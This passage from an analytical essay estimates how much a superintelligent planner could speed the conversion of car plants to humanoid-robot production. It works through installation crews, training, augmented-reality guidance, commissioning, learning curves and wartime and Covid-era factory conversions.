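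The last two reports may describe different stages. When Muñoz spoke to Semafor for *Hyundai-LG opening battery plant after US ICE raid causes monthslong delays* (2026), parts of the battery-making process had already begun, but that is far short of mass production. Five months later, Nam described the plant as recently completed. The raid may not explain all of the remaining delay, because American tax credits for electric cars had ended in the meantime and the owners may have had less reason to hurry. The interruption to machine installation, which lasted about two months, is a better measure of the delay caused by the experts' absence.

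Kang reports that since the raid, Korean companies have sent fewer people to the United States and still struggle to find skilled workers there. The two governments have not created a visa for short-term technicians. Existing business visas allow some work on equipment but not ordinary employment, and that distinction is hard to apply when installation, training, inspection and trial production overlap.

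A shortage of specialists would cause much longer delays if a hundred plants needed retooling at once. Suppose a machine builder has 300 specialists and each plant needs 100 of them for four months. The builder can serve three plants at a time, so a hundred plants take more than 11 years. If ten specialists could do the job of a hundred by directing local workers, the builder could serve 30 plants at a time and finish in 16 months. Using fewer specialists at each plant could therefore save far more time than speeding up any one installation.

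### Training the plant's own staff

The people who will run the line need different amounts of training. The times below are rough figures for factory work in general, since no humanoid plant has published its own.

| Role | What they learn | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | One or more stations, quality checks and what to do when the line stops | Days to a few weeks |
| Maintenance worker | How to find faults in the new machines and repair them safely | Weeks to months with experience, about four years for an apprentice |
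| Line technician | How to adjust robot programs, cameras and machine settings | About a week for a basic robot course, then months of practice |

In a converted car plant, many mechanics and technicians already know robot arms, conveyors and control systems, so they mainly have to learn the new machines. A plant that opens in a town without such people can train operators quickly, but mechanics need longer to gain experience.

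Most operator training can run alongside installation. Suppose a plant has 1,500 operators, each of whom needs two weeks at a practice station, and 30 trainers who can each teach five people at a time. The plant trains 150 operators every two weeks and finishes in 20 weeks. If an AI tutor let each trainer supervise 15 people, the same training would take 8 weeks, but the plant would need 450 practice stations instead of 150. The 20-week schedule already fits within a conversion of 6 to 10 months, so the AI might save the company money without bringing the launch forward.

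Workers can learn some things only on the real line. Operators can practise fitting a robot's knee at a bench, but they can't learn there how their station behaves when the previous one runs late. Mechanics learn a lot by watching the installers correct faults, which is one reason the arrests in Georgia also interrupted training. Most of the people now making batteries there are local, according to Semafor, although Korean experts helped set up the factory.

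### Guiding unskilled workers through phones and glasses

An AI could try to make up for missing experts by telling ordinary workers what to do. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note for the think tank Forethought, proposes giving workers phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. The AI would watch each person, give advice in real time and adjust the plan for everyone else.

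Researchers have tested a simpler version, augmented reality, for decades. It uses glasses, a screen or a projector to add instructions to the worker's view, such as an arrow on the next bolt. In 2003 Arthur Tang and colleagues at Michigan State University asked 75 people to build a model from toy bricks. Those who saw the instructions overlaid on the bricks made 82% fewer errors than those with other kinds of instructions.

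The savings in time are smaller. Abdullah summarises an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which an assembly task took 131 seconds with augmented reality and 160 with instructions on a screen, a 1.2-fold speed-up. Augmented reality also reduced errors. In another experiment, by Hou and Wang, people trained with augmented reality finished in 7.4 minutes, compared with 11.9 for those trained with a 3D manual, a 1.6-fold speed-up.

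Other results are less encouraging, and Abdullah calls the evidence on time and errors mixed. Visual guidance has cut completion time by 31% while significantly increasing errors, and a different assembly aid reduced errors but tended to slow people down. Belsito, Franciosi and Di Pasquale (2024), in *The Impact of Augmented Reality Devices on Operator Performance in Manufacturing Contexts*, reviewed earlier case studies and found that work got faster with some devices, including projectors and monitors, but not with all.

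Markus Funk and colleagues tested projected instructions in a factory for 11 full working days. The instructions helped untrained workers learn the job but slowed down experts, who presumably no longer needed to be told each step.

Repair is closer to what installers do. Steven Henderson and Steven Feiner at Columbia University tested augmented reality with six military mechanics working in the turret of an armoured vehicle. The mechanics found the right place to work more quickly than they did with an ordinary screen, but they didn't finish the tasks sooner. Guidance can save the time a worker spends looking and deciding, but the worker still has to do the physical work.

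These experiments probably underestimate what a superintelligence could do. Most of the systems showed fixed instructions, but an AI with a camera could notice a mistake, answer a question or change the method. In a trial with 12 people and a toy truck, those whose system pointed out their errors seemed to recover faster. An AI could also diagnose faults that most human experts could not. The speed-up could be far larger than 1.6 on a task where an untrained worker would otherwise be stuck for days.

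But some skills depend on feel. A good fitter can tell by touch when a shaft is slightly out of line, and a rigger learns how a heavy load swings. The AI would have to replace that feel with sensors or teach it through practice. It would also need the machine builder's drawings and service records, which a company may refuse to share. And a mistake is much more serious with a 20-ton press or a live cable than with toy bricks, so laws and insurers would probably still require qualified people for some jobs. A team of ten specialists directing 90 local workers is therefore more plausible than a team of a hundred local workers with only phones.

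### Forethought's tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. They get this figure by multiplying three gains, and say they are uncertain how large each one is.

| Source of the gain | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3× | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
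| More manual workers | 2× | People who lose desk jobs to AI move to physical work |
| All three | 12×, rounded to 10× | |

The first factor comes partly from studies of mostly manual jobs, in which a worker one standard deviation above average produces about 1.2 times the average output. A worker three standard deviations above average would then produce 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times the average, or 1.9 times according to a similar study. If output follows a normal distribution, only about one worker in 740 is that good, so the estimate assumes that AI could bring nearly everyone up to the level of the very best. The experiments with augmented reality give some support for gains of 1.2 to 1.6 times, but they compare one kind of instruction with another, mostly on short tasks.

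The second factor uses firms two standard deviations above the average, which three papers estimate are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Davidson and Hadshar stop at two standard deviations because AI can improve a firm's planning much faster than its physical equipment. Even so, some of the gap probably comes from better machines, and some from better workers, who are already included in the first factor. Studies also often infer productivity from sales, so a firm that can charge high prices may look more efficient than it is.

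The third factor is not based on any study, and it measures the number of workers rather than how much each one does. Adding workers might help a hundred plants find enough crews, but at a single plant it would soon cause the crowding described earlier.

One could more cautiously assume that guidance closes only half of the gap to the best workers, which gives a factor of 1.3 rather than 1.6, and use 1.7 for better organisation. Leaving out the extra workers, these two factors multiply to 2.2, compared with 6 for Davidson and Hadshar's first two factors.

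The estimate may also be too low. The best workers may be further ahead than a normal distribution implies, especially in jobs that involve diagnosis. An AI might find methods that no worker or firm uses today. Countries with low wages and poorly run factories could gain more than the United States, where most of the evidence seems to come from. But industries such as metals and chemicals could gain less, since much of their equipment already runs day and night at a pace workers don't control.

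Even if the estimate is right, a rise in output per worker does not shorten a project by the same factor. The one-shift installation schedule has 120 days of labour and 7 days of hardening. In the table, each productivity figure applies only to the labour.

| Case | Gain in labour productivity | Total (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 127 | 1 |
| Cautious estimate | 2.2 | 62 | 2.1 |
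| Davidson and Hadshar's first two factors | 6 | 27 | 4.7 |
| The same, waiting 308 days for switchgear | 6 | 310 | 1.03 |

The speed-up in the last row is relative to 318 days, the total for an ordinary crew that also has to wait for the switchgear. Installation could conceivably be five times as fast if AI-directed labour works as well as Davidson and Hadshar hope and all the equipment is already on site.

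### If robots do the installing

Davidson and Hadshar expect capable robots to take over physical work gradually, after a period in which AI directs human workers. The largest benefit for installation might be that skills can be copied from one robot to another. Once one robot had learned to align a particular battery machine, its maker could load that skill into thousands of others, so no plant would have to wait for 30 people to get their visas back.

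Robots could also work nearly all the time. One working 150 hours a week would match the hours of 3.75 people working 40-hour weeks. Robots could follow a shared plan more exactly than human crews and work in dust or darkness. A line that nobody entered while it was running would need fewer fences and light curtains, although inspectors would still want proof that people could repair it safely. Installation would still have to wait for concrete and transformers, at least until other robots had raised the output of transformer factories.

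The first wave of conversions would come before there were enough robots to do this. Denain and Rivière put the workforce that builds a Tesla Gigafactory at 2,000 people. A hundred projects of that size would need 200,000 people at once, or about 53,000 robots that worked as fast as people for 150 hours a week. TrendForce expects the whole industry to ship roughly that many humanoids in 2026. Converting an existing plant should need fewer workers than building a new one, but robot makers couldn't sell the robots they sent to install production lines.

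## Debugging the line and raising output

A line that has passed every safety test may still not make good robots. Engineers still have to commission it and ramp up its output, and the ramp-up alone can take longer than the rest of the conversion, as Musk expects at Fremont. A superintelligence might save a lot of time here because much of the work is finding out what is wrong, but the saving depends largely on how often engineers have to run the line to find out.

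### Why a correctly installed line fails

Suppose one robot arm puts a finger joint into a fixture and the next arm drives in a screw. The second arm's program may wait for a signal that the first never sends, because the arms came from two companies that assumed different orders of events. The first arm's gripper may drop every joint from one supplier because that supplier's castings are 0.2 mm narrower than the sample the programmer used. When the screwdriving station pauses, joints may pile up behind it until a sensor counts two as one. At full speed, a joint that stayed steady during slow trials may still be swinging when the next gripper closes.

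Wünsch's 2008 Munich thesis, *Methoden für die virtuelle Inbetriebnahme automatisierter Produktionssysteme*, describes similar faults in real plants. Machines from different suppliers often don't match, and errors in robot programs cause collisions or slow the line down. Teams develop the parts of a control system in parallel, so nobody can test the whole system until the end. Wünsch cites an estimate that mistakes during development cause more than 85% of the faults and damage in commissioning. If that is right, a better planner could in principle prevent most of these problems before anyone switches the line on.

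Small faults do a lot of harm because they add up along the line. Suppose each of ten stations works 95% of the time, each stops at random, and any stop halts the whole line. The share of the time that the line runs is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

so it stands still 40% of the time, although every station looks fairly reliable. The next table shows the same calculation for longer lines and better stations.

| Stations in series | Each works 95% of the time | Each works 99% | Each works 99.9% |
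|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |

Engineers can reduce this effect with buffers, small stocks of unfinished robots between stations that let the rest of the line keep running when one station stops briefly. With large enough buffers, the ten-station line would run almost 95% of the time. But buffers take up floor space, and if a station starts making bad parts, workers may not notice until they have a whole buffer of them.

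Besides stoppages, a new line loses output because engineers usually run it slowly at first and some of its products fail inspection. If a line runs 60% of the time at 70% of its planned speed, and 80% of the robots pass inspection, its usable output is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 34% of what was planned. A line built for 20,000 robots a week would make about 6,700 usable ones.

### How much of commissioning is software

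Wünsch traces three often-cited figures on commissioning to a 1997 study by the VDW, the German machine tool builders' association. Commissioning takes 15 to 25% of a project's total time, work on the electrical and control systems takes up to 90% of commissioning, and software errors cause up to 70% of that work. Software errors therefore account for at most 9 to 16% of the project's total time, the product of the three figures.

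The words "up to" appear in Wünsch's diagram but not in the text beside it, so a reader could easily mistake the highest values for averages. Wünsch also calculates that removing every fault in advance would save 8.1 to 13.5% of the project, which fits a software share of 60% rather than 70%. According to an older estimate cited in the thesis, commissioning as a whole averages 13% of a machine builder's order, with a range of 7 to 20%.

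By the VDW's highest figures, perfect control software would make commissioning 2.7 times as fast but the whole project only 1.2 times as fast. The figures come from individual machine-building projects and exclude the ramp-up, which begins after the customer accepts the equipment. Software has probably become more important since 1997, because machines have more sensors and exchange more data. In *Virtuelle Inbetriebnahme mechatronischer Systeme unter Einbeziehung realer Industriesteuerungen von Bosch Rexroth*, Hofmann, Schweig and Mikelsons also attribute the largest part of commissioning work to errors in control software.

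### Testing the code on a simulated line

Most automated lines use programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that read the sensors and switch the motors and valves. In virtual commissioning, engineers connect a real controller to a simulated line, which sends it the signals real machines would send. Programmers can then correct the code while toolmakers are still building the equipment.

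It is hard to measure how much time simulation saves on a real project because commissioning is so unpredictable. Zäh and colleagues therefore ran an experiment, which they describe in *Nutzen der virtuellen Inbetriebnahme* (2006). According to Wünsch, 60 programmers each wrote control software for the same small can press, which had 10 actuators and 17 sensors, and then got the real press working. Half of them could test their code on a simulated press first. The exercise took about two and a half hours on average.

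| Measure | Without simulation | With simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Required functions working when real commissioning began | 37% | 84% |
| Time for real commissioning | 100% | 25% |
| Total time, including programming | 100% | 85% |

Commissioning went four times as fast, but the whole job went only 1.2 times as fast because the programmers still had to write the code. The researchers also gave the second group a finished simulation, so the experiment leaves out the large amount of work a real plant would have to do to build one.

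Lee and Park (2014), in *Survey on the virtual commissioning of manufacturing systems*, also report a 75% cut in commissioning time. They reviewed earlier research and did not survey factories. They took the figure from a 2011 article by Koo and colleagues on control programs in the car industry, and attribute the cut to the system being in a better state when real commissioning began. Both the figure and the explanation match the Munich experiment, so this may be the same result reported third-hand rather than independent confirmation.

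Evidence from real projects is weaker. Rockwell Automation's *Avoid costly last minute surprises with virtual commissioning* describes a baggage-handling company, Daifuku Webb, whose engineers spent about three weeks at an airport rather than several months. Rockwell sells simulation software and presumably chose a favourable example. The three weeks also exclude the testing the engineers did beforehand. In *Virtual Commissioning and the Use of Extended Reality and Automated Testing*, Kunz, Weber and colleagues accept that the method can save time and reduce defects, but note that fewer companies use it than one would expect.

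Lee and Park say adoption has been slow because building the simulated machines takes too much time. Engineers have to model each device's shape, joint movements and response to every signal, often doing much of this by hand. An AI that could build the whole model from the design files would remove the main obstacle. It could also test thousands of unlikely situations that would be dangerous to try on real machines, such as a sensor sticking while a worker opens a safety gate.

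AI can write the control code as well. In 2024 Mohamad Fakih and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, had language models write programs for industrial controllers and correct them using a compiler and automatic checks. The share of programs that passed rose from 47% to 72%. Models have become much better at programming since then, so more of the remaining errors will come from wrong descriptions of the machine rather than mistakes in the code. For example, the code may wait half a second, as the description specifies, for a clamp that takes 0.7 seconds to close when its oil is cold.

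Simulation will not catch everything of this kind. Wünsch cites a rule of thumb from 1990 that engineers can test about 80% of a control program's functions in advance. The remaining work is mostly setting up the motors and adjusting the sensors on the real machines. Better models have presumably raised the share since then.

### Learning as output rises

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) studies the best-documented ramp-up, at a car plant that made nearly 200,000 cars a year. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that average defects per car fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks. The eight weeks start with the first week in which the plant made more than 100 cars, after several weeks of prototypes and training, so the figure leaves out the worst period.

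According to NBER's *Learning by Doing* (2012), a summary of the same research, defects halved each time the total number of cars made rose tenfold. As a formula,

defects per car = D × (N/100)^−0.3

where N is the number of cars made so far and D is the defect rate at the hundredth car. By this formula, an 80% fall takes about 21,000 cars. The first 900 cars after the hundredth bring as much improvement, proportionally, as the next 9,000.

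Levitt and colleagues also investigated where the knowledge was held. A second shift started seven weeks after the first, and its workers had only watched the first shift for a week. If the workers had held most of the knowledge, the new shift should have repeated many of the first shift's mistakes, but it began with about as few defects as the first shift had by then. Although workers found many of the problems, most of the solutions became part of the plant's procedures and equipment.

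If a hundred plants are being converted, lessons from one can help the others. Once engineers at one plant find that a fixture needs a longer pin, the other plants can order the longer pin. Wünsch cites a claim that companies can cut commissioning time by up to 87.5% through better design and experience with identical machines. But some lessons apply only where they were learned. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that some knowledge is lost when a company moves a new process from the site where it was developed to another plant. Converted car plants differ in their floors, power supplies and old equipment, so some knowledge would probably be lost between them too.

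### Experiments and output

Engineers do a lot of other work while the number of cars is rising, so the formula for the car plant doesn't show that a factory improves simply by making more cars. Jovanovic (1995) points out that much of what looks like learning from production comes from costly investment at the start, such as training, extra engineers and getting new equipment running. Hatch and Mowery similarly conclude that chip makers improved through deliberate work on their processes, not as a by-product of volume. A superintelligence could do much more of that deliberate work, so it need not follow the same curve.

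But deliberate work often needs the line. To find out whether a slower screwdriver prevents cracked housings, engineers have to run the screwdriver slowly for a while, and the plant makes fewer robots in the meantime. Suppose a line can make 1,000 robots a week, of which half are good at first. Without experiments, the share of good robots rises by one percentage point a week. If engineers use a fifth of the line's time for experiments during the first ten weeks, it rises by four points a week until it reaches 90%. (These numbers are invented.)

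| Period | Good robots without experiments | Good robots with experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 500 | 400 |
| Week 6 | 550 | 560 |
| Week 11 | 600 | 900 |
| First 10 weeks in total | 5,450 | 5,440 |
| First 20 weeks in total | 11,900 | 14,440 |

The gains from the experiments make up for the lost production after about ten weeks. Experiments are most valuable early because they improve every robot built afterward, but that is also when customers are waiting and each lost robot may cost the company most. Running the line faster to make up for the lost time can cause more defects. A superintelligence could choose more informative experiments and so use less of the line's time.

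A superintelligent planner might also leave some problems alone for a while. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The copy-exactly ramp-up strategy*, describe ramp-up as closing the many gaps between the process as written down and how it runs at large volume. Each change can open new gaps. In their mathematical model, a company does best to delay changes when it knows little at first, learning is difficult, demand grows steeply and the product will soon be obsolete. All of these conditions could apply to a new humanoid robot in a race to build as many as possible. The planner may therefore have to accept a mediocre design for several months, even after finding a better one.

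### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla had already struggled to raise output of the Model 3, a cheaper electric car, in 2017 and 2018. Musk wanted a far more automated factory than other car makers had, and planned to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017. Tesla delivered the first cars in July. It had made 260 by the end of September, against a forecast of more than 1,500. It made another 2,425 in the last three months of the year, and first made 5,000 in a week at the end of June 2018, six months late.

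The worst delay was at the Nevada plant that assembled the battery modules. In November 2017 Musk told investors that a contractor had let Tesla down on part of the line, and that Tesla had rewritten 20 to 30 person-years of software in four weeks. But Tesla still had to wait for the matching equipment, which he warned would take much longer to make and install. Workers assembled modules partly by hand while Tesla's German subsidiary Grohmann built another automated line, which Tesla flew to Nevada in 2018.

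At Fremont, several problems came from automating tasks that people do easily. Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyors that was supposed to bring parts to the line. It had also built a robot with cameras to place fibreglass mats on the battery packs, but it was bad at picking up soft, fluffy material. Engineers then compared cars with and without the mats and found no difference in cabin noise, so they dropped the mats. Musk wrote in April 2018 that excessive automation had been a mistake and that humans were underrated.

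In June Tesla set up an additional, much less automated assembly line in a large tent beside the factory. That line made about a fifth of the Model 3s in the week when the company's output of the car reached 5,000.

A better planner could have avoided some of this. Engineers knew long before 2017 that robots struggle with floppy materials, and a few test drives would have shown that the mats were unnecessary before anyone ordered a robot to place them. But a planner might not have been able to predict every fault in the battery line. Tesla's engineers were confident in their design too, and the line's failure delayed them by months partly because the plant had no simpler method ready. A superintelligence that knew the limits of its predictions might keep room for manual stations until the automatic ones worked reliably.

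### Whether a superintelligence would need fewer trials

Davidson and Hadshar also expect robots to get cheaper as companies make more of them. They estimate that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before robots became twice as easy to make. Those figures come from human industries, and the debate over their essay was partly about whether a superintelligence would learn faster.

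One guess in that debate is that a superintelligence would learn perhaps ten times as much from each unit. It would gain a large advantage once, when it took over from human engineers, and then improve along the same curve as they would. The opposing view is that the curve would be steeper, because a better engineer needs fewer attempts at every stage. The car plant's formula shows how much the two views differ. The last column assumes the steeper curve, with defects falling by three quarters, rather than half, for each tenfold rise in production.

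| Defects per car, compared with the ordinary plant's hundredth car | Cars needed, ordinary plant | Ten times as much learned per car | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 100 | 320 |
| 20% | 21,000 | 2,100 | 1,450 |
| 10% | 210,000 | 21,000 | 4,600 |

With a steeper curve, the advantage over the ordinary plant grows from 3 times to 46 times, and it would keep growing. Critics see no reason why the gap should widen without limit. Defenders reply that this happens when theory replaces trial and error. A modern engineer can calculate how much load a rope bridge will carry and build it correctly the first time, whereas earlier builders may have needed generations of failed bridges. The gap would also widen if human engineers reached a limit that a superintelligence could pass. The two views may be hard to tell apart in practice, since several one-off improvements in a row would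 look like a steeper curve.

A more basic objection is that some facts about a line aren't in any data until it runs. Nobody has recorded how a particular floor shakes when two presses strike together, or how a new rubber fingertip grips after a week of dust and oil. A superintelligence could work out which of these effects might matter, but it couldn't know their size without measuring them.

The planner may not always need to know the exact size of an error. If the edge of a hole is sloped, for example, a pin slides in even when the robot arm misses by a millimetre. The planner can also measure the old plant's floor before ordering the new machines. Designs that tolerate errors usually have drawbacks, such as a looser joint or a slower station, and they only protect against problems that the planner thought of.

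The rope bridge is therefore a better guide to some parts of a robot factory than to others. The physics of moving boxes and driving screws is well understood, and there are decades of records on both, so a superintelligence might get those stations nearly right the first time. A new robot hand with many tiny gears and cables has no such record. Learning ten times as much from each unit seems possible for the hand, but that is still a guess.

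### Trials and the time they take

A simple formula separates the two ways of shortening a ramp-up:

ramp-up time = number of rounds × time per round

A round is one cycle of finding a fault, fixing it and checking the repair. Only rounds that have to follow one another count, because engineers can work on several faults at once. But some faults hide others. For example, engineers can't test the tenth station at full speed while the ninth delivers parts at half speed. A planner could reduce this problem by supplying the tenth station with parts made elsewhere.

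Suppose a ramp-up takes 30 rounds of 14 days each, about 60 weeks in all. In each round, 3 days go to waiting for the fault, 4 to diagnosis, 4 to changing the equipment and 3 to checking the result. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Case | Rounds | Days per round | Total (weeks) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineers | 30 | 14 | 60 | 1 |
| Instant diagnosis | 30 | 10 | 43 | 1.4 |
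| A third as many rounds | 10 | 14 | 20 | 3 |
| A third as many rounds, instant diagnosis | 10 | 10 | 14 | 4.2 |
| A tenth as many rounds, instant diagnosis | 3 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

As with prototypes, needing fewer rounds saves far more time than thinking faster. The Munich experiment fits this pattern, since simulation cut both the number of missing functions and the real commissioning time to about a quarter. The experiment used a small press with few surprises, so a fourfold reduction would be harder to achieve on a whole factory.

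How long each round of debugging takes depends partly on the line's output. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one robot in 1,000, a plant has to make about 3,000 robots. That takes six weeks at 500 robots a week but about a day at 20,000 a week. Checking the repair takes another 3,000 or so. Rare faults can therefore delay a ramp-up most at the start, when the line is making few robots.

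A superintelligence could find some of these faults sooner by looking for warning signs. If a screwdriver records the force on every screw, an AI may notice after a few dozen robots that the force is drifting towards the point where housings crack. As with reducers, this would catch gradual faults but not a single bad casting in a thousand.

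## What past crash conversions achieved

Governments and companies have sometimes had to quickly change what their factories make. They spent freely, ran extra shifts and, in wartime, could order other customers to wait. Their results show how quickly human planners can retool factories when little else matters. Kokotajlo and colleagues also use the conversions of the Second World War as the baseline for their forecast of a fivefold speed-up.

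### The plan for 500 aircraft a day

In December 1940, a year before the United States entered the war, Walter Reuther of the car workers' union published a plan to build 500 fighter planes a day in car plants. Reuther, a former toolmaker, argued that car makers used only about half their capacity over a year. He thought they could reach 500 planes a day within six months if they pooled the idle machines and shared the work on a single standard fighter. They would also postpone their next annual model change so that the toolmakers who normally cut new body dies could make aircraft tooling.

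The industry replied that only 10 to 15% of its machine tools would be suitable. A machine built to drill one engine block thousands of times could not simply drill a different one, and aircraft designs changed too often for mass production. Executives also did not want to share control of their plants with a union. The government did not adopt the plan, and in 1941 the industry made nearly 3.8 million cars.

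After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the government stopped civilian car production, and the last cars left the lines in February 1942. Car makers then used a much larger share of their existing machines for war production than they had predicted, although they also needed many new ones. By the end of the war they had made about 27,000 complete aircraft and more than 450,000 aircraft engines, as well as tanks, trucks and guns.

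Reuther was right that car makers could build aircraft, but far too optimistic about the rate. At his rate of 500 a day, 27,000 aircraft would have taken 54 days. Total US production peaked at 9,113 aircraft in March 1944, or 294 a day. Many of these were bombers that weighed several times as much as a fighter, so the comparison is a little unfair to Reuther.

The engineering work did not require the 14-month delay between the plan and the end of car production. A superintelligent adviser might have shortened the delay, but only by persuading the government and the car makers to give up profitable sales before the country was at war.

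### From cars to tanks and naval aircraft

Some plants changed over very quickly once car production stopped. Cadillac finished its first M5 light tank 55 days after its last car. The tank used two Cadillac car engines and the company's automatic gearboxes. Cadillac had already built and tested a prototype in 1941, so the 55 days leave out the earlier design work.

General Motors faced a bigger change on the East Coast, where it had five plants that made cars or car parts. In January 1942 it combined them into a new division, Eastern Aircraft, to build two naval aircraft designed by Grumman. Grumman supplied drawings and complete aircraft held together with temporary screws, so that GM's engineers could take them apart and see how the parts fitted together. The first fighter GM assembled flew at the end of August, about seven months after the division was formed.

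Seven months is within the 6 to 10 months that Denain and Rivière allow for retooling an American assembly plant today, although switching from cars to aircraft is a much bigger change than switching from one car model to another. But Eastern Aircraft completed only a few dozen aircraft in 1942. It built most of its roughly 13,000 wartime aircraft in 1944 and 1945.

Engineers sometimes lost a lot of time redoing drawings. Stanley Hooker, who worked on the Merlin aircraft engine at Rolls-Royce, recalls in his memoir *Not Much of an Engineer* (1984) that Ford's British engineers said they could not build the engine from his company's drawings. The tolerances were too wide for Ford, not too tight as Hooker had assumed. Rolls-Royce's skilled fitters adjusted each part by hand, but Ford needed any part to fit any engine. Ford's engineers spent about a year redrawing the engine, then made it in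 very large numbers.

A superintelligence could probably redo a set of drawings in hours, so better AI would remove this kind of thinking time. But the engines might not have arrived a year sooner, because Ford was building and equipping its Manchester factory during the same period.

### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, was new rather than converted, but it tested whether a car maker's methods would work for a very different product. Ford broke ground in April 1941 and promised a B-24 bomber every hour. The first one made from Ford's own parts came out 17 months later, in September 1942. The plant reached about one an hour in 1944, roughly three years after groundbreaking, and built about 8,700 bombers, including kits that other companies assembled.

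Consolidated, which designed the B-24, was already building it in San Diego, mostly by methods that relied on skilled workers fitting parts together. Ford's engineers had to break the design into pieces that less skilled people could make and assemble on a moving line. They also chose hard steel dies like those used for car bodies. These dies last for a very large number of parts but are slow and expensive to change.

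That choice went badly at first because the Army kept changing the bomber. Crews returning from combat wanted more guns, better armour or a different fuel system, and each change could make dies and fixtures useless. The Army eventually let factories build identical aircraft in blocks and sent the finished ones to separate centres for the latest modifications. This matches the advice in Terwiesch and Xu's model to delay changes during a ramp-up.

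Ford also struggled to keep workers. The site was in the countryside, with too little housing nearby, and the government was rationing petrol and tyres. Many people who took jobs there soon left for work closer to home, and their replacements needed training.

Better planning could have avoided some of this. The housing shortage was predictable, and so was the risk of cutting permanent dies for a design that was still changing. Nobody in 1941 could have worked out what crews would learn over Germany in 1943. Still, the ramp-up took longer than building the plant and making the first bomber, and it had the most delays that a good planner might have foreseen.

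### The shortage of machine tools

New and converted plants both needed machine tools. American toolmakers raised their annual output from about $200 million in 1939 to about $1.3 billion in 1942, doubling it roughly every 13 months. They did this by running day and night, training new workers and passing simpler jobs to other companies. Orders still grew faster than output for much of the period, so the wait for new tools grew too.

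The government tried to ration the machines by giving military orders a priority rating. This helped as long as few orders had the highest rating. As officials gave it to more and more orders, it gave each one little priority over the others.

American machine tool output peaked in late 1942, about a year before arms production as a whole, and had fallen by more than half by 1944. Factories needed the tools before they could make arms, so arms output in 1943 depended on decisions made in 1940 and 1941, when the country was still at peace.

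By 1942 the armed forces were asking for more than the economy could supply. The economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan worked out that the plans for 1943 were impossible. They argued that trying to meet them would produce less than a smaller programme, because new factories would use up steel that existing ones needed and then stand half finished. After a bitter argument, the military cut its plans by more than a tenth. Late in 1942 officials announced a new system that gave each agency a fixed amount of steel, copper and aluminium to divide among its contractors, so that orders could no longer exceed the supply.

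These improvements in planning came more than two years after rearmament began. A superintelligence with good data could have made the same calculations at the start, although nobody knows how many months that would have saved. The improvements may be the best wartime evidence that planning can shorten production and waiting times across a whole economy.

### Productivity in the war

Economists disagree about whether wartime pressure made factories more efficient. The economic historian Alexander Field argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that it mostly did not. Field finds that total factor productivity, which compares output with the labour and equipment used, fell in American manufacturing during the war. Output rose enormously, but mainly because factories used more people, more machines and longer hours. Field blames the fall in productivity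 on the sudden switch to unfamiliar products and on shortages of materials, which stopped some production lines and led some companies to hoard supplies.

Ethan Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2024) uses records from aircraft plants and finds that production lines became more productive when the government ordered more of the aircraft they made. The gains were larger at plants that were already short of capacity, where managers improved their methods, subcontracted work and did more to reduce absenteeism. To separate cause from effect, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy, which altered demand for each type of aircraft for reasons unrelated to how well a plant was run.

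The two findings are compatible. Field's figures cover all of manufacturing and include the disruption of changing products, while Ilzetzki follows production lines that were already making aircraft. Together they suggest that switching products disrupted production, but that plants under strain then found ways to improve. Most of the improvements Ilzetzki describes were ideas that managers could have used earlier. A superintelligence might supply them from the first week, before a crisis forced people to look for them.

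### How fast output grew

For their study of robot production, Denain and Rivière compared how fast output of various goods grew before and after demand suddenly rose. The next table gives the doubling times implied by their growth rates.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 37 months | 8 months |
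| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 30 months | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | No growth | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 80 months | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1× | 1.7× | No growth | 16 months |

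By one estimate, growth accelerated by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. This estimate divides the later annual growth factor by the earlier one, which for fighter planes gives 2.8/1.25 = 2.2. But the doubling time for fighters fell from 37 months to 8, which is 4.6 times as fast. Both figures are correct, so a quoted wartime speed-up is ambiguous unless the measure is stated.

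Neither number measures how long it took to retool a plant. National output grew because the country added plants, workers and shifts at the same time. It could have grown just as fast if each conversion had taken a year, as long as enough plants started together. The growth rates before the shock are also hard to use because American tank production was already rising 2.57-fold a year from a tiny base. Synthetic rubber grew very fast in percentage terms, but the industry took four years to build.

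Denain and Rivière apply these accelerations to a sudden surge in demand for robots at the end of 2027. Three years later, the world would be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. When they instead consider factories and reducers in detail, they call 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. The second method gives lower numbers largely because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. They assume human managers throughout and note that demand for robots that could replace workers might be far stronger than in any of their historical cases. Unlike a wartime government, however, a robot company can't redirect whole industries.

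### Ventilators and masks in 2020

In the first months of the Covid pandemic, hospitals feared running out of ventilators. Ventec, a small company near Seattle, made a portable one but could build only a few hundred a month. It began working with General Motors on 20 March 2020. The first ventilators from GM's electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, reached hospitals on 17 April, four weeks later. By the end of August the partners had delivered the 30,000 that the American government had ordered, an average of about 220 a day.

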